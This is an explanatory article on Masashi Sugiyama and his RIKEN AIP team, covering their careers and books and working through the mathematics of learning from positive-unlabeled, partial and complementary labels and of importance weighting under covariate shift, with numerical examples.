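# Masashi Sugiyama, RIKEN AIP and the Imperfect Information Learning Team

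## Who Masashi Sugiyama is and what problem the team studies

Masashi Sugiyama (born 1974) is a Japanese computer scientist who works on machine learning, the part of AI in which programs learn a task from data. Since 2016 he has directed the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP), a national AI research center in Tokyo, and he is also a professor at the University of Tokyo. Much of his research, and that of the Imperfect Information Learning Team he leads at AIP, deals with data that don't meet the requirements of textbook methods. Some examples have no label, some have the wrong one, and some come from a setting unlike the one where the program will be used. Such data are often the best available in medicine, robotics and disaster response, and a method that ignores the defects can look accurate in the laboratory and then fail on real patients.

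### Career and posts

Sugiyama earned all three of his degrees in computer science at Tokyo Institute of Technology, finishing the doctorate in March 2001, and stayed on as assistant professor and, from 2003, associate professor. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists five research stays in Berlin between 2000 and 2005, all at the computing institute FIRST. The longest ran from June 2003 to October 2004, on a fellowship from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation. He spent part of 2006 at the University of Edinburgh. In October 2014 he moved to the University of Tokyo as professor in the Department of Complexity Science and Engineering. He joined AIP as a senior visiting scientist when it opened in April 2016 and became director that July, aged 41.

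Sugiyama directs RIKEN AIP. RIKEN, which he once described in a job notice as Japan's largest comprehensive research institution, divides the center's research among three groups. RIKEN AIP's *Organization* page names him as director of one of them, the Mathematical Intelligence Group, which studies the theory of machine learning. He also directs the Imperfect Information Learning Team, which belongs to that group, and heads the unit that runs the center's computers. Most of the group's other teams have their own directors, so their results are not Sugiyama's.

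Sugiyama holds his university chair alongside his RIKEN post, and people move between the two institutions. In 2022, for example, Nan Lu was both a doctoral student in his department and a research assistant at AIP. This overlap makes it hard to tell from a list of publications which work belongs to his university laboratory and which to the RIKEN team.

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their most important work at three conferences, NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), ICML and ICLR, and Sugiyama has contributed to all three. He was program co-chair of NeurIPS in 2015 and general co-chair in 2016, then sat on its executive board until the end of 2022. He has been on the ICML board since July 2025, as RIKEN AIP (2025) announced that October. His invited talk at ICLR 2023 in Kigali, Rwanda, *Importance-Weighting Approach to Distribution Shift Adaptation* (2023), is a useful guide to how he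 organizes the field. He has also been associate editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, a leading journal, since 2024. In a 2023 talk at MIT, *Machine Learning from Weak, Noisy, and Biased Supervision*, he described himself as a consultant to several local startups.

According to RIKEN AIP, IBM gave Sugiyama a faculty award in 2007 for work on machine learning under changing conditions, and Japan's education and science minister gave him the Young Scientists' Prize in 2014 for work on density ratios, a tool for handling such change. He received the Japan Academy Medal in 2017 for his machine-learning research as a whole.

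### The team

In *Imperfect Information Learning Team*, RIKEN explains that machine learning has done well with big data, but that in some fields nobody can collect much data. The team therefore develops algorithms that learn accurately from limited information, works out their theoretical properties, and applies them in areas from basic science to business. RIKEN AIP now describes the same work but calls the information "imperfect", and adds that the team builds foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other developers adapt to particular tasks.

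That addition fits a team with its roots in scarce data because even foundation models, which train on more data than any others, can face a mismatch between the data they learned from and the work they then do. In *Importance Weighting for Adaptive Learning under Distribution Shifts*, a later ICLR talk, Sugiyama applies his older methods to the post-training of large language models, the stage after the main training run. The team's research has moved in the same direction. One of the ICML papers that RIKEN AIP (2026) announced in May, by Ximing Li, Gang Niu, Sugiyama and others, is about how the tasks in a language model's instruction training interfere with one another.

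The team studies a wider range of problems than its name suggests. *Researcher positions at RIKEN-AIP* (Sugiyama, 2022), a job advertisement, lists weakly supervised learning (learning from missing, incomplete or indirect labels), transfer learning, learning from noisy labels, imitation learning and adversarial learning. In imitation learning, a program copies demonstrated behavior. Adversarial learning concerns inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes.

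In 2026 RIKEN AIP lists thirty members besides Sugiyama: six staff researchers (four of them postdocs), sixteen visiting scientists, and eight students and part-time workers. RIKEN's list has thirty-five because it still includes Gang Niu, Takashi Ishida, Bo Han and two more postdocs. The AIP list is probably newer, because Soichiro Nishimori is a visiting scientist there and a part-time worker on the RIKEN list, and people usually move from part-time worker to visiting scientist.

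Visitors outnumber staff on either count. Visiting scientists often have a main job elsewhere, as Li does at Jilin University in China, and the position also keeps former students attached to the team. Nan Lu is now a visiting scientist, as is Yu-Jie Zhang, who won a dean's award for a doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 2025. By 2022, Ishida was a lecturer at the University of Tokyo and Tomoya Sakai was a senior researcher at the electronics company NEC, but both remained visiting scientists at AIP. The team is more like a small office in central Tokyo with a large network of collaborators than a laboratory of thirty people.

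### Loss, risk and the two assumptions

Nearly all of the team's methods start from one piece of standard theory, and a medical example is enough to explain it.

Suppose a hospital wants a program that detects a disease from a blood test. The input, x, is the list of measurements for one patient. The label, y, is +1 if the patient has the disease and −1 if not. A classifier, f, turns the measurements into a score, f(x), and the program reports the disease when the score is above zero.

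A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest one equals 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. It is hard to train with because a small adjustment to the classifier usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, which gives no information about which way to adjust next. Researchers therefore train with a smooth substitute, commonly the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), which is close to zero when the score f(x) is firmly on the right side and increases steadily as the score moves to the wrong one.

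What the hospital cares about is the average loss over all the patients it will ever test. This is the risk:

R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)]

The symbol E stands for the average over the whole population, with each kind of patient counted as often as such patients turn up. With the simple 0-or-1 loss, R(f) is the probability of a wrong diagnosis. Nobody can calculate it, since most of those patients have not yet walked in. The hospital does have records of n past patients, though, and can compute the average loss on those:

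R̂(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Empirical risk minimization means choosing the classifier with the lowest empirical risk. A classifier that misdiagnoses 60 of 1,000 past patients has an empirical risk of 0.06 under the simple loss.

For any classifier f fixed in advance, the expected value of R̂(f) is exactly R(f), and the two get closer as the number of records grows. This is why a low average on old records suggests a low average on new patients. The classifier with the lowest average will look somewhat better on the records than it really is, because it has also fitted their chance patterns. Researchers call this overfitting and check for it on records kept out of training. But the argument holds only if every record has the correct label and the recorded patients are a fair sample of future ones, and real data break both conditions.

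Some labels may be wrong. If 5 percent of the diagnoses on file are wrong, a classifier that is right about every patient has an empirical risk of 0.05, while one that has memorized the records, errors included, has an empirical risk of zero. Empirical risk minimization would select the second. Other labels may be missing. A disease registry lists only confirmed cases, and people outside it may or may not have the disease, so the part of the empirical risk that covers healthy patients cannot be computed. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning is the study of how to train a classifier on such data.

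When the other condition fails, and the training data don't resemble the data in use, the failure is harder to notice. Suppose the program misdiagnoses 2 percent of older patients and 20 percent of younger ones. The training records come from a clinic where nine patients in ten are older, so the average error there is 3.8 percent. The hospital then uses the program to screen a town where only three people in ten are older, and the error rate rises to 14.6 percent, although only the mix of patients has changed. This is covariate shift, the best-studied kind of distribution shift. The classical remedy is importance weighting, which gives more weight to training records of the kinds that are more common in actual use than in the training data.

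*Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which Sugiyama co-wrote, gives several reasons why training and test data differ: environments change, people collect samples in biased ways, privacy rules keep some data out, and labels cost too much. In the 2023 keynote, Sugiyama sorted the threats to reliable machine learning into insufficient information and label noise, which are both problems with the labels, and data bias, which is a difference between training and test data.

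Sugiyama and the team typically keep empirical risk minimization and correct the average. They look for a formula that can be computed from the defective data and still estimates the true R(f), then minimize that. The advantage, as Sugiyama said in the keynote's section on weak supervision, is that this works with any loss, any classifier and any optimization method. Because the correction is in the formula, it works for both a simple linear rule and a deep neural network, which is one reason ideas from before deep learning became dominant are still in use. However, each corrected formula needs some extra knowledge in place of the missing labels or the missing resemblance, such as the share of ill people in the population, and the estimate will be wrong if that knowledge is wrong.

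### The books as a map of the research

Sugiyama has written or edited books for most stages of this research program, and their order shows that the work on distribution shift came before the work on weak supervision.

The earliest of them is *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a collection that Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama, Anton Schwaighofer and Neil Lawrence edited for MIT Press in 2009. It belongs to a series that grew out of NIPS workshops, and Sugiyama had co-organized one in 2006 on training and test inputs with different distributions. The editors give the example of a spam filter that takes years to build, by which time the spam has changed. They complain that textbook methods assume such changes don't happen. The contributors disagreed about how much correction the problem needs. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter, argues that covariate shift does no harm if the model of how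 outputs depend on inputs is correct, but causes problems if it is not, for instance when the model is too simple. Sugiyama's chapter, with Neil Rubens and Klaus-Robert Müller, covers how to choose a model, and which examples to have labeled, when the inputs have shifted.

Two books followed in 2012. *Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Sugiyama and Kawanabe, 2012) narrows the subject to covariate shift and covers its theory, algorithms and applications. The method weights each training example by the ratio of how probable such an input is in use to how probable it was in training. *Density Ratio Estimation in Machine Learning* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, 2012) is about finding that ratio. Its central idea is to estimate the ratio directly instead of estimating the two probability densities and dividing. Densities are hard to estimate when each input has many measurements,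 and dividing one rough estimate by another makes the errors worse. The summary from the publisher, Cambridge University Press, compares this approach with the support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary between two classes without first working out how either class is distributed. The book also presents the ratio as a tool for many other tasks.

The two textbooks from 2015 are broader. *Statistical Reinforcement Learning* (Sugiyama, Hachiya and Morimura, 2015) treats reinforcement learning, in which a program finds good behavior by trial and reward, as a problem of statistical estimation. Hirotaka Hachiya was one of the students Sugiyama advised at Edinburgh in 2006. *Introduction to Statistical Machine Learning*, published by Morgan Kaufmann, is a general course in the subject.

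Sugiyama's earlier books predate AIP, but *Machine Learning from Weak Supervision* (MIT Press, 2022) is largely the team's work. At least five of its six authors (Sugiyama, Ishida, Lu, Sakai and Niu) held posts at AIP when it came out, and the sixth is Han Bao. The book brings together several years of papers on learning without full labels. Its central idea is in the subtitle, *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach*. One framework covers PU learning, learning from two unlabeled sets, and labels that only narrow down the answer or name a class the example does not belong to. The closing chapters address two problems the framework creates. The corrected averages can overfit, and many of them require an estimate of the class prior, the true share of positive cases.

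## Learning when labels are missing or incomplete

PU learning is a good introduction to the team's approach because its central derivation takes only three lines. In the registry example, the hospital has its confirmed cases and blood tests from people nobody has examined for the disease, but no confirmed healthy patients.

Such data are common. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) gives the example of medical records, which usually list the diseases a patient has but not the ones the patient doesn't have. Diabetes often goes undiagnosed, so a patient may have it even if the record doesn't list it. Similarly, advertisers know which ads a person clicked, but the person may have found some of the others interesting too.

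The naive solution is to treat everyone not on the registry as healthy. The program then learns to label undiagnosed patients as healthy, though they are the people the hospital most wants to find.

### Work before Sugiyama

Sugiyama did not invent PU learning. François Denis published a theoretical study of learning from positive examples in 1998. In *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2005), Denis, Gilleron and Letouzey investigated algorithms that need only positive and unlabeled data.

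In 2008, Elkan and Noto described a simple correction in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. Suppose every ill person has the same chance, c, of being on the registry. The hospital can train an ordinary classifier to predict who is on the registry, then divide the predicted probability by c to estimate the chance that a patient is ill. If c is 0.2 and a patient has a 12 percent chance of being on the registry, the patient has a 60 percent chance of being ill.

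Other early methods either searched the unlabeled data for examples that were almost certainly negative or treated all of it as negative but gave it less weight. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues object in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017) that the search relies on rules of thumb and that finding good weights takes a lot of computation.

### Rewriting the risk

Sugiyama, Marthinus du Plessis and Gang Niu developed an unbiased risk estimator for PU learning, a corrected formula whose expected value equals the true risk. They published it in 2014 and 2015, before RIKEN AIP existed. The 2014 paper lists du Plessis and Sugiyama at the University of Tokyo and Niu at the Chinese company Baidu.

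Let π be the class prior, here the share of ill people in the population. The risk has one part for ill people and one for healthy people:

R(f) = π E_P[loss(f, +1)] + (1 − π) E_N[loss(f, −1)]

E_P is the average over ill people (positives) and E_N the average over healthy people (negatives). The hospital can estimate the ill part from its registry, but it has no data for the healthy part. It does have the unlabeled patients, who are a mixture of both groups. If it treats all of them as healthy and averages the loss, the result is

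E_U[loss(f, −1)] = π E_P[loss(f, −1)] + (1 − π) E_N[loss(f, −1)]

The last term is the missing one, and the registry supplies the term before it. Subtraction gives

(1 − π) E_N[loss(f, −1)] = E_U[loss(f, −1)] − π E_P[loss(f, −1)]

For example, suppose π is 0.4, and treating everyone as healthy gives a mean loss of 0.44 on the unlabeled patients and 0.80 on the registry patients. Healthy people then contribute 0.44 − 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.12 to the risk. They are 60 percent of the population, so we can calculate their mean loss as 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.2 without identifying any of them.

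The 2014 and 2015 papers differ in the loss function. In 2014 du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, used losses for which loss(f, +1) + loss(f, −1) always equals 1. The formula then simplifies to

R(f) = 2π E_P[loss(f, +1)] + E_U[loss(f, −1)] − π

This is an ordinary problem of separating registry patients from unlabeled ones, with the registry patients weighted by 2π. They also showed that the hinge loss, the standard choice for support vector machines, can put the boundary between the classes in the wrong place. The ramp loss, which levels off at 0 and 1, avoids this error. But no loss with this property is convex, so training can get stuck in a poor local minimum.

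*Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015), by the same three researchers, solves this by keeping the full formula and choosing a loss, such as the logistic loss, for which loss(f, +1) − loss(f, −1) = −f(x). The two terms for registry patients then combine into a straight line, and for a linear classifier the problem has one lowest value, which standard methods can find.

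### When the estimate falls below zero

The healthy part of the risk is an average of losses, so it can't be negative, but its estimate is the difference between averages over two separate samples and can fall below zero.

Neural networks make this likely. The formula subtracts the loss for classifying registry patients as healthy, so training can lower the total by making that loss as large as possible. A simple classifier can only do this by giving high scores to everyone who resembles those patients, including undiagnosed people in the unlabeled data, which raises the loss on the unlabeled data and offsets the reduction. A large network can instead memorize the registry patients, giving them very high scores and everyone else low ones, so the loss on the unlabeled data no longer offsets the reduction. If the loss has no upper limit, as with the logistic loss, the estimate can fall without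 limit.

Take π = 0.4 again, but with a mean loss of 0.35 on the unlabeled patients and 0.95 on the registry patients when the hospital treats both as healthy. The healthy part is now 0.35 − 0.38 = −0.03, which no true risk can be. Kiryo and colleagues replace any such value with zero:

R̃(f) = π E_P[loss(f, +1)] + max{0, E_U[loss(f, −1)] − π E_P[loss(f, −1)]}

where the averages are now over the data in hand. If the two losses for each patient add up to 1, registry patients have a mean loss of 0.05 when the hospital treats them correctly as ill. The old estimate of the total risk is 0.4 × 0.05 − 0.03 = −0.01, and the new one is 0.02.

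The new estimator is no longer unbiased. It is too high on average because it sometimes gives a higher estimate than the old one and never a lower one. Kiryo and colleagues prove that for a fixed classifier this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows, provided the classifier's true mean loss on negatives is above zero.

Setting the value to zero isn't enough in training, though, because a constant has no effect on how the network is adjusted, and the remaining term would push the scores of registry patients even higher. The training algorithm computes the difference for a small random batch of registry and unlabeled patients. If the difference is above a tolerance, −β, the algorithm makes a normal adjustment to lower the whole estimated risk. If not, it adjusts the network only to raise the difference, with a step size multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Kiryo and colleagues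 used β = 0 and γ = 1, so a batch at −0.03 would trigger a full step to raise the difference, partly undoing the memorizing.

They tested the method on four datasets, each with 1,000 labeled positives and the entire training set as unlabeled data:

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | π | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | even or odd handwritten digits | 60,000 | 0.49 | 6 layers |
| epsilon | a standard two-class dataset | 400,000 | 0.50 | 6 layers |
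| 20News | two groups of newsgroup topics | 11,314 | 0.44 | 5 layers |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of vehicles or animals | 50,000 | 0.40 | 13 layers |

They plot test error over training, averaged over ten random samples, and give no table of final error rates. The unbiased estimator overfitted on all four datasets and the non-negative one did not. The non-negative method also beat ordinary supervised learning on MNIST, epsilon and CIFAR-10, and roughly matched it on 20News.

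The win over supervised learning is less surprising given that the supervised classifiers had 1,000 positives but only 250 to about 560 negatives. Kiryo and colleagues chose the number of negatives with earlier theory in mind. *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning* (Niu, du Plessis and colleagues, 2016) had compared upper bounds on the errors of the two approaches and found that PU learning is likely to win when π/√n_P + 1/√n_U is smaller than (1 − π)/√n_N, where the n's count positive, unlabeled and negative examples. For CIFAR-10 the two sides are about 0.017 and 0.025. With more than about 1,230 negatives, the condition would favor supervised learning. Unlabeled data can make up for a shortage of negatives, but a hospital that can get enough confirmed healthy patients would probably do better to use them as negatives.

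### The class prior and the choice of labeled cases

The formula needs π, which can't be determined from the data alone. If 2 percent of a town's residents are on the registry, perhaps 2 percent are ill and doctors have found them all, or perhaps 10 percent are ill and doctors have found one in five. Bekker and Davis list the extra assumptions that would determine π. The strongest is that ill and healthy people never have the same test results. A weaker one is that everyone in some recognizable group of patients is ill. The share of that group on the registry then shows what fraction of cases doctors find.

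One way to estimate π is to scale up the distribution of positive examples until it accounts for as much of the unlabeled data as possible. This overestimates π when the classes overlap, because it counts healthy people who resemble ill ones as ill. In *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2016) reduce the error by penalizing any fit in which the positives alone would exceed all the data at some point. Work on the problem continued for years, and a list of conference papers from RIKEN AIP (2022) includes *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, by Yu Yao of the University of Sydney with Niu, Sugiyama and others.

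An error in π can matter a lot. In the first example above, with losses of 0.44 and 0.80, using 0.5 for π instead of 0.4 would cut the healthy part of the risk from 0.12 to 0.04. Kiryo and colleagues tried values from 20 percent too low to 20 percent too high. On MNIST, the results got worse as the error grew, and low values did more harm than high ones. On the other three datasets, a value that was too high did as well as the true one or better, and on CIFAR-10 the best value was 20 percent too high. Kiryo and colleagues suggest that a high π makes the correction apply more often, which reduces overfitting. If so, high values did well more because the error in π happened to offset some of the overfitting than because the method is robust to a wrong π.

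The formula also assumes that the labeled positives are typical of all positives, which is often false in medicine. Bekker and Davis note that whether an ill person sees a doctor depends on income and on how bad the symptoms are. A registry will then contain too many severe cases. Subtracting their average loss won't remove the mild cases from the unlabeled data, so the classifier can learn to label mildly ill people as healthy.

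If the hospital knows how likely each type of patient is to get a diagnosis, it can reweight the registry to compensate, but it usually doesn't know. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, a 2025 conference paper, notes that existing methods either estimate those probabilities or make very restrictive assumptions about how positives get their labels. It proposes a more general assumption. Any method needs some assumption, because the data contain no information about the kinds of ill people who never reach a doctor.

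### Problems with the evidence

Most experiments in this field can't detect that problem. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (Saunders and Freitas, 2022) reviews 51 papers that propose PU methods. In 42, the researchers took a fully labeled dataset and hid some of the labels. This lets them measure errors exactly, but if they hide labels at random, the labeled positives are typical by construction. Nine of the 42 tested only one proportion of hidden positives. Saunders and Freitas also criticize the use of accuracy, which 19 papers report. If 1 percent of people have a disease, a program that calls everyone healthy is 99 percent accurate.

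In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025), a team led by Wei Wang and Dong-Dong Wu that included Niu and Sugiyama compared 17 methods on four datasets and found two more flaws.

One flaw is that many researchers choose a method's settings using labeled negatives, which real users of PU learning don't have. Wang and colleagues propose a substitute measure that needs only positive and unlabeled data. This is 2π times the share of positives that the classifier gets right, plus the share of unlabeled examples that it calls negative. On average it equals the true accuracy plus π, so it ranks classifiers correctly. On one version of CIFAR-10, for example, a method called Holistic-PU reached 81.8 percent accuracy with settings chosen using true labels, but 50.2 percent, about the same as guessing, with settings chosen using the substitute.

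The other flaw is in how researchers build the data. The estimators of du Plessis and Kiryo assume that the unlabeled data have the same share of positives, π, as the population. Many experimenters instead label some positives and remove them from the pool. If π is 0.4 and they remove half of the positives, the share in the remaining pool is 0.2/0.8, or 25 percent, and the formula subtracts too much. Putting the labeled positives back into the pool when computing the unlabeled loss corrects this. Kiryo's experiments had already used the entire training set as the unlabeled data.

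On the same version of CIFAR-10, the remedy raised the accuracy of the non-negative method from 82.0 to 85.5 percent and that of the older unbiased method from 80.2 to 85.9 percent, making the two about equally accurate. Wang and colleagues kept the best version of each network from the whole course of training, which probably avoided the unbiased method's worst overfitting, so their results don't contradict the 2017 result. The new results suggest that stopping training at the right time can provide much of the benefit of the non-negative correction.

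No method was the most accurate in every test. Dist-PU, with the same remedy, had the highest accuracy on that version of CIFAR-10, at 87.1 percent. When Wang and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 classes differently, its accuracy was 72.6 percent, lower than that of several older methods. Niu and Sugiyama have an interest in these results because their own estimators are among the methods that the remedy improves. But the argument for the remedy is simple arithmetic, and the code is public.

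Miao Zhang, Junpeng Li and two colleagues at Yanshan University in China, who are not members of Sugiyama's team, published two extensions of this work in late 2025. One of them, *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), replaces the cutoff at zero with a target. If π is 0.4, a perfect classifier has a mean loss of 0.4 when the hospital treats all unlabeled patients as healthy, so the method penalizes a mean loss above or below 0.4. The 0.35 in the example above would count as an error before any subtraction. The target is right only if perfect classification is possible, which it isn't for many diseases.

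*Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, by the same four researchers, deals with several known classes and an unlabeled pool that also contains an unknown class. Its method combines a rewritten risk with a non-negativity correction.

### Labels that rule out a class or carry a confidence

The same rewriting works for other kinds of incomplete label. A complementary label names a class that an example does not belong to. It is easier to say that a photograph doesn't show a horse than to choose the right one of a hundred animals. Suppose there are K classes and the label is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones. The risk is then the expected value of

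[sum of the losses for all K classes] − (K − 1) × [loss for the class ruled out]

With ten classes and the simple 0-or-1 loss, a correct prediction scores 9 − 9 = 0. A wrong prediction scores 9 if the label rules out the predicted class, which occurs one time in nine, and 0 otherwise. Wrong predictions therefore have the correct average score of 1, but this average comes from rare large values, so the method needs many examples. The minus sign also means that estimates can again become negative. If some wrong classes are more likely than others to be ruled out, the formula also requires those probabilities, much as PU learning requires π.

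Positive-confidence data consist of positive examples only, each with a probability, r, that an example with those measurements is positive. Takashi Ishida, Niu and Sugiyama proposed learning from such data in 2018. A company might know its own customers and how likely each was to buy, but nothing about its rivals' customers. Where r is 0.8, there is one negative for every four positives, so each positive example can also stand in for a quarter of a negative one. The risk becomes

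R(f) = π E_P[loss(f, +1) + ((1 − r)/r) × loss(f, −1)]

Here π multiplies everything and doesn't affect which classifier is best, so nobody has to estimate it. Nothing is subtracted, so the estimate can't go negative. The weak point is low confidence. An example with r = 0.1 counts as nine negatives and one with r = 0.05 counts as nineteen, so a small error in r can dominate the result.

### Partial labels and the ICLR 2022 honorable mention

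A partial label is a set of candidates, one of which is correct. An annotator may know that a dog is a husky or a malamute but not which. A complementary label is the extreme case, in which every class but one is a candidate. A common approach first gives all the candidates equal weight, trains a network, and then shifts weight toward the candidates to which the network assigns higher probabilities. This can reinforce the network's early mistakes.

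PiCO, the best-known work on this problem with a link to the team, reduces that risk by also learning which images resemble each other. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and training pulls together the lists for images that seem to share a class and pushes the others apart. PiCO keeps a typical list, or prototype, for each class and moves an image's label toward the candidate with the nearest prototype. The improved labels then improve the grouping, which improves the labels further. Unlike the methods above that rewrite the risk, PiCO tries to identify each image's label.

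PiCO was one of three papers to receive an honorable mention at ICLR 2022, behind seven award winners, according to *Announcing the ICLR 2022 Outstanding Paper Award Recipients* (Liu, Finn and colleagues, 2022). The selection committee, which started with 58 candidates, praised PiCO for coming close to the results of full supervision. Haobo Wang, Ruixuan Xiao, Gang Chen and Junbo Zhao of Zhejiang University in China wrote the paper with Yixuan Li of the University of Wisconsin, Lei Feng and Gang Niu. RIKEN AIP gives Niu's affiliation as AIP and Feng's as Chongqing University and AIP, so the center can claim some of the credit, though it did not lead the work. Sugiyama was not an author of PiCO, but he co-wrote another paper on partial labels at the same conference, *Exploiting Class Activation Value for Partial-Label Learning*, whose first author was Fei Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

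Partial-label research had the same trouble with comparisons as PU learning. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues, including Niu and Sugiyama, found that inconsistent experiments had made some early algorithms look worse than they were, and that these could beat many later, more complicated ones. They also had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, choose candidate labels for CIFAR-10 images, so that researchers can test methods on labels that people actually confuse.

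## Learning when training data differ from real use or contain wrong labels

PU learning usually assumes that the unlabeled patients are a representative sample of the people the program will later test. When the training data come from a different population, Sugiyama's main tool is importance weighting, which the team now also uses to handle wrong labels and to train language models.

### Covariate shift and importance weights

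Take again the hospital that trains its program on one clinic's records and then screens a town with a different mix of patients. Let p_train(x) be how common patients with measurements x are in the records, and p_use(x) how common they are in the town. Under covariate shift these differ, but patients with the same measurements are equally likely to be ill in both places. A classifier's mean loss on such patients, L(x), is therefore also the same in both, and the risk in the town is

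R(f) = Σ p_use(x) L(x) = Σ p_train(x) × [p_use(x)/p_train(x)] × L(x)

where the sum runs over all possible measurements. The last expression is an average over the clinic's patients that multiplies each loss by the ratio in brackets, the importance weight. If the hospital knows the weights, it can estimate the risk in the town from the clinic's records.

For example, suppose group A makes up 80 percent of the records but only 20 percent of the town, group B makes up the rest of each, and the mean loss is 0.1 on A and 0.4 on B. The plain average over the records is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for B, so the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.4 = 0.34, which is the true risk in the town.

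Weighting makes the estimate less stable. Of the 100 records, the 20 from group B now carry 80 percent of the total weight, so a few unusual patients among them can change the result a lot. A standard formula for the equivalent number of unweighted records divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. The result here is 100²/325, so the 100 weighted records carry about as much information as 31 unweighted ones. If a group is missing from the records altogether, weighting cannot correct for that.

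The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed this weighting for covariate shift in 2000. He also proposed a compromise between full weighting and no weighting, in which each weight is raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weights in the example become 0.5 and 2. The 100 records are then worth 64 equally weighted ones, but the estimated risk, after dividing by the total weight, is 0.25 instead of 0.34.

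### Choosing a model and estimating the weights

Covariate shift does harm only when the model is too simple to fit all inputs well, so critics argued that a complex enough model makes weights unnecessary. In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) replied that an overly complex model gives unstable results, so its complexity still has to be chosen well, and the usual method for doing so also fails under covariate shift.

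That usual way is cross-validation, which trains a model on part of the records, tests it on the rest, and repeats with different parts. The held-out patients come from the same clinic as the training patients, so the test favors models that do well there. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) multiplied each held-out loss by its importance weight. They proved that when one record is held out at a time, the expected result equals the risk in use of a classifier trained on one fewer record. The proof holds for any loss, model and training method.

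In one of their tests, they fitted a straight line to 150 noisy points from a curve, with the test points further along the curve than most of the training points. They used cross-validation to choose the exponent for the weights. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mean test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with weighted cross-validation, close to the 0.069 achieved by the best possible choices. This is a toy problem that suits the method, but they also applied the method to brain-computer interfaces, where a user's signals change between the training session and later use.

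The proof assumes that the weights are known, but in practice they rarely are. Estimating p_use and p_train separately and then dividing works badly when there are many measurements. The ratio can be much simpler than either density. If the town differs from the clinic only in its age mix, the weight depends only on age, however complicated the blood tests are. Estimating both densities would also require learning how blood test results vary with age, which cancels out in the division.

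The 2008 method, KLIEP, estimates the ratio directly. It fits a weight function ŵ so that ŵ(x) × p_train(x) is as close as possible to p_use(x) in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. In practice, it maximizes the average of log ŵ(x) over inputs from the town while keeping the average of ŵ(x) over the clinic's records at 1. The hospital needs blood tests from the town, but no diagnoses.

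Takafumi Kanamori, Shohei Hido and Sugiyama followed in 2009 with a least-squares version, which minimizes

½ × (average of ŵ(x)² over the records) − (average of ŵ(x) over the town)

Up to a constant, this is half the average squared error of the weights, but computing it doesn't require the true weights. In the two-group example, with weights a for A and b for B, the minimum is where 0.8a = 0.2 and 0.2b = 0.8. This gives the correct values, a = 0.25 and b = 4.

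### Do weights still matter in large neural networks?

Deep learning revived the old criticism in a stronger form. A large network can usually classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to accept errors on some examples to avoid them on others. Once the loss is close to zero on both groups, multiplying it by 0.25 or 4 makes little difference.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. Early on, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end, for most of the weights, the results were indistinguishable from unweighted training. The same happened with BERT, a language model, in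 judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. However, the effect took over 100 passes to settle, and people normally train BERT for three or four.

L2 regularization, which penalizes large network parameters, restored some of the effect of importance weighting, as did batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton objected that the strength of the correction then depends on a setting unrelated to the shift. Removing examples from one class, however, did change the results. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later offered a theoretical explanation for why the effect fades.

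The team's best-known work on weighting for deep networks deals mainly with a different problem, which is how to estimate the weights for complex data such as images. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, point out a circular dependency. Estimating weights for images requires a good network to summarize them, but training a good network requires the weights. Their answer, dynamic importance weighting, alternates between the two. For each small batch of training data, it

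1. computes the network's loss on each training example and on a few examples from a small validation set that represents real use,
2. finds weights that make the distribution of training losses match that of the validation losses, and
3. adjusts the network using the weighted losses, then moves to the next batch.

Because the losses depend on the labels as well as the images, the method can also handle wrong labels. An image paired with a wrong label hardly ever occurs in correctly labeled data, so by the formula above its weight should be near zero. If 40 percent of labels are wrong, the correctly labeled images should get a weight of about 1/0.6, or 1.67.

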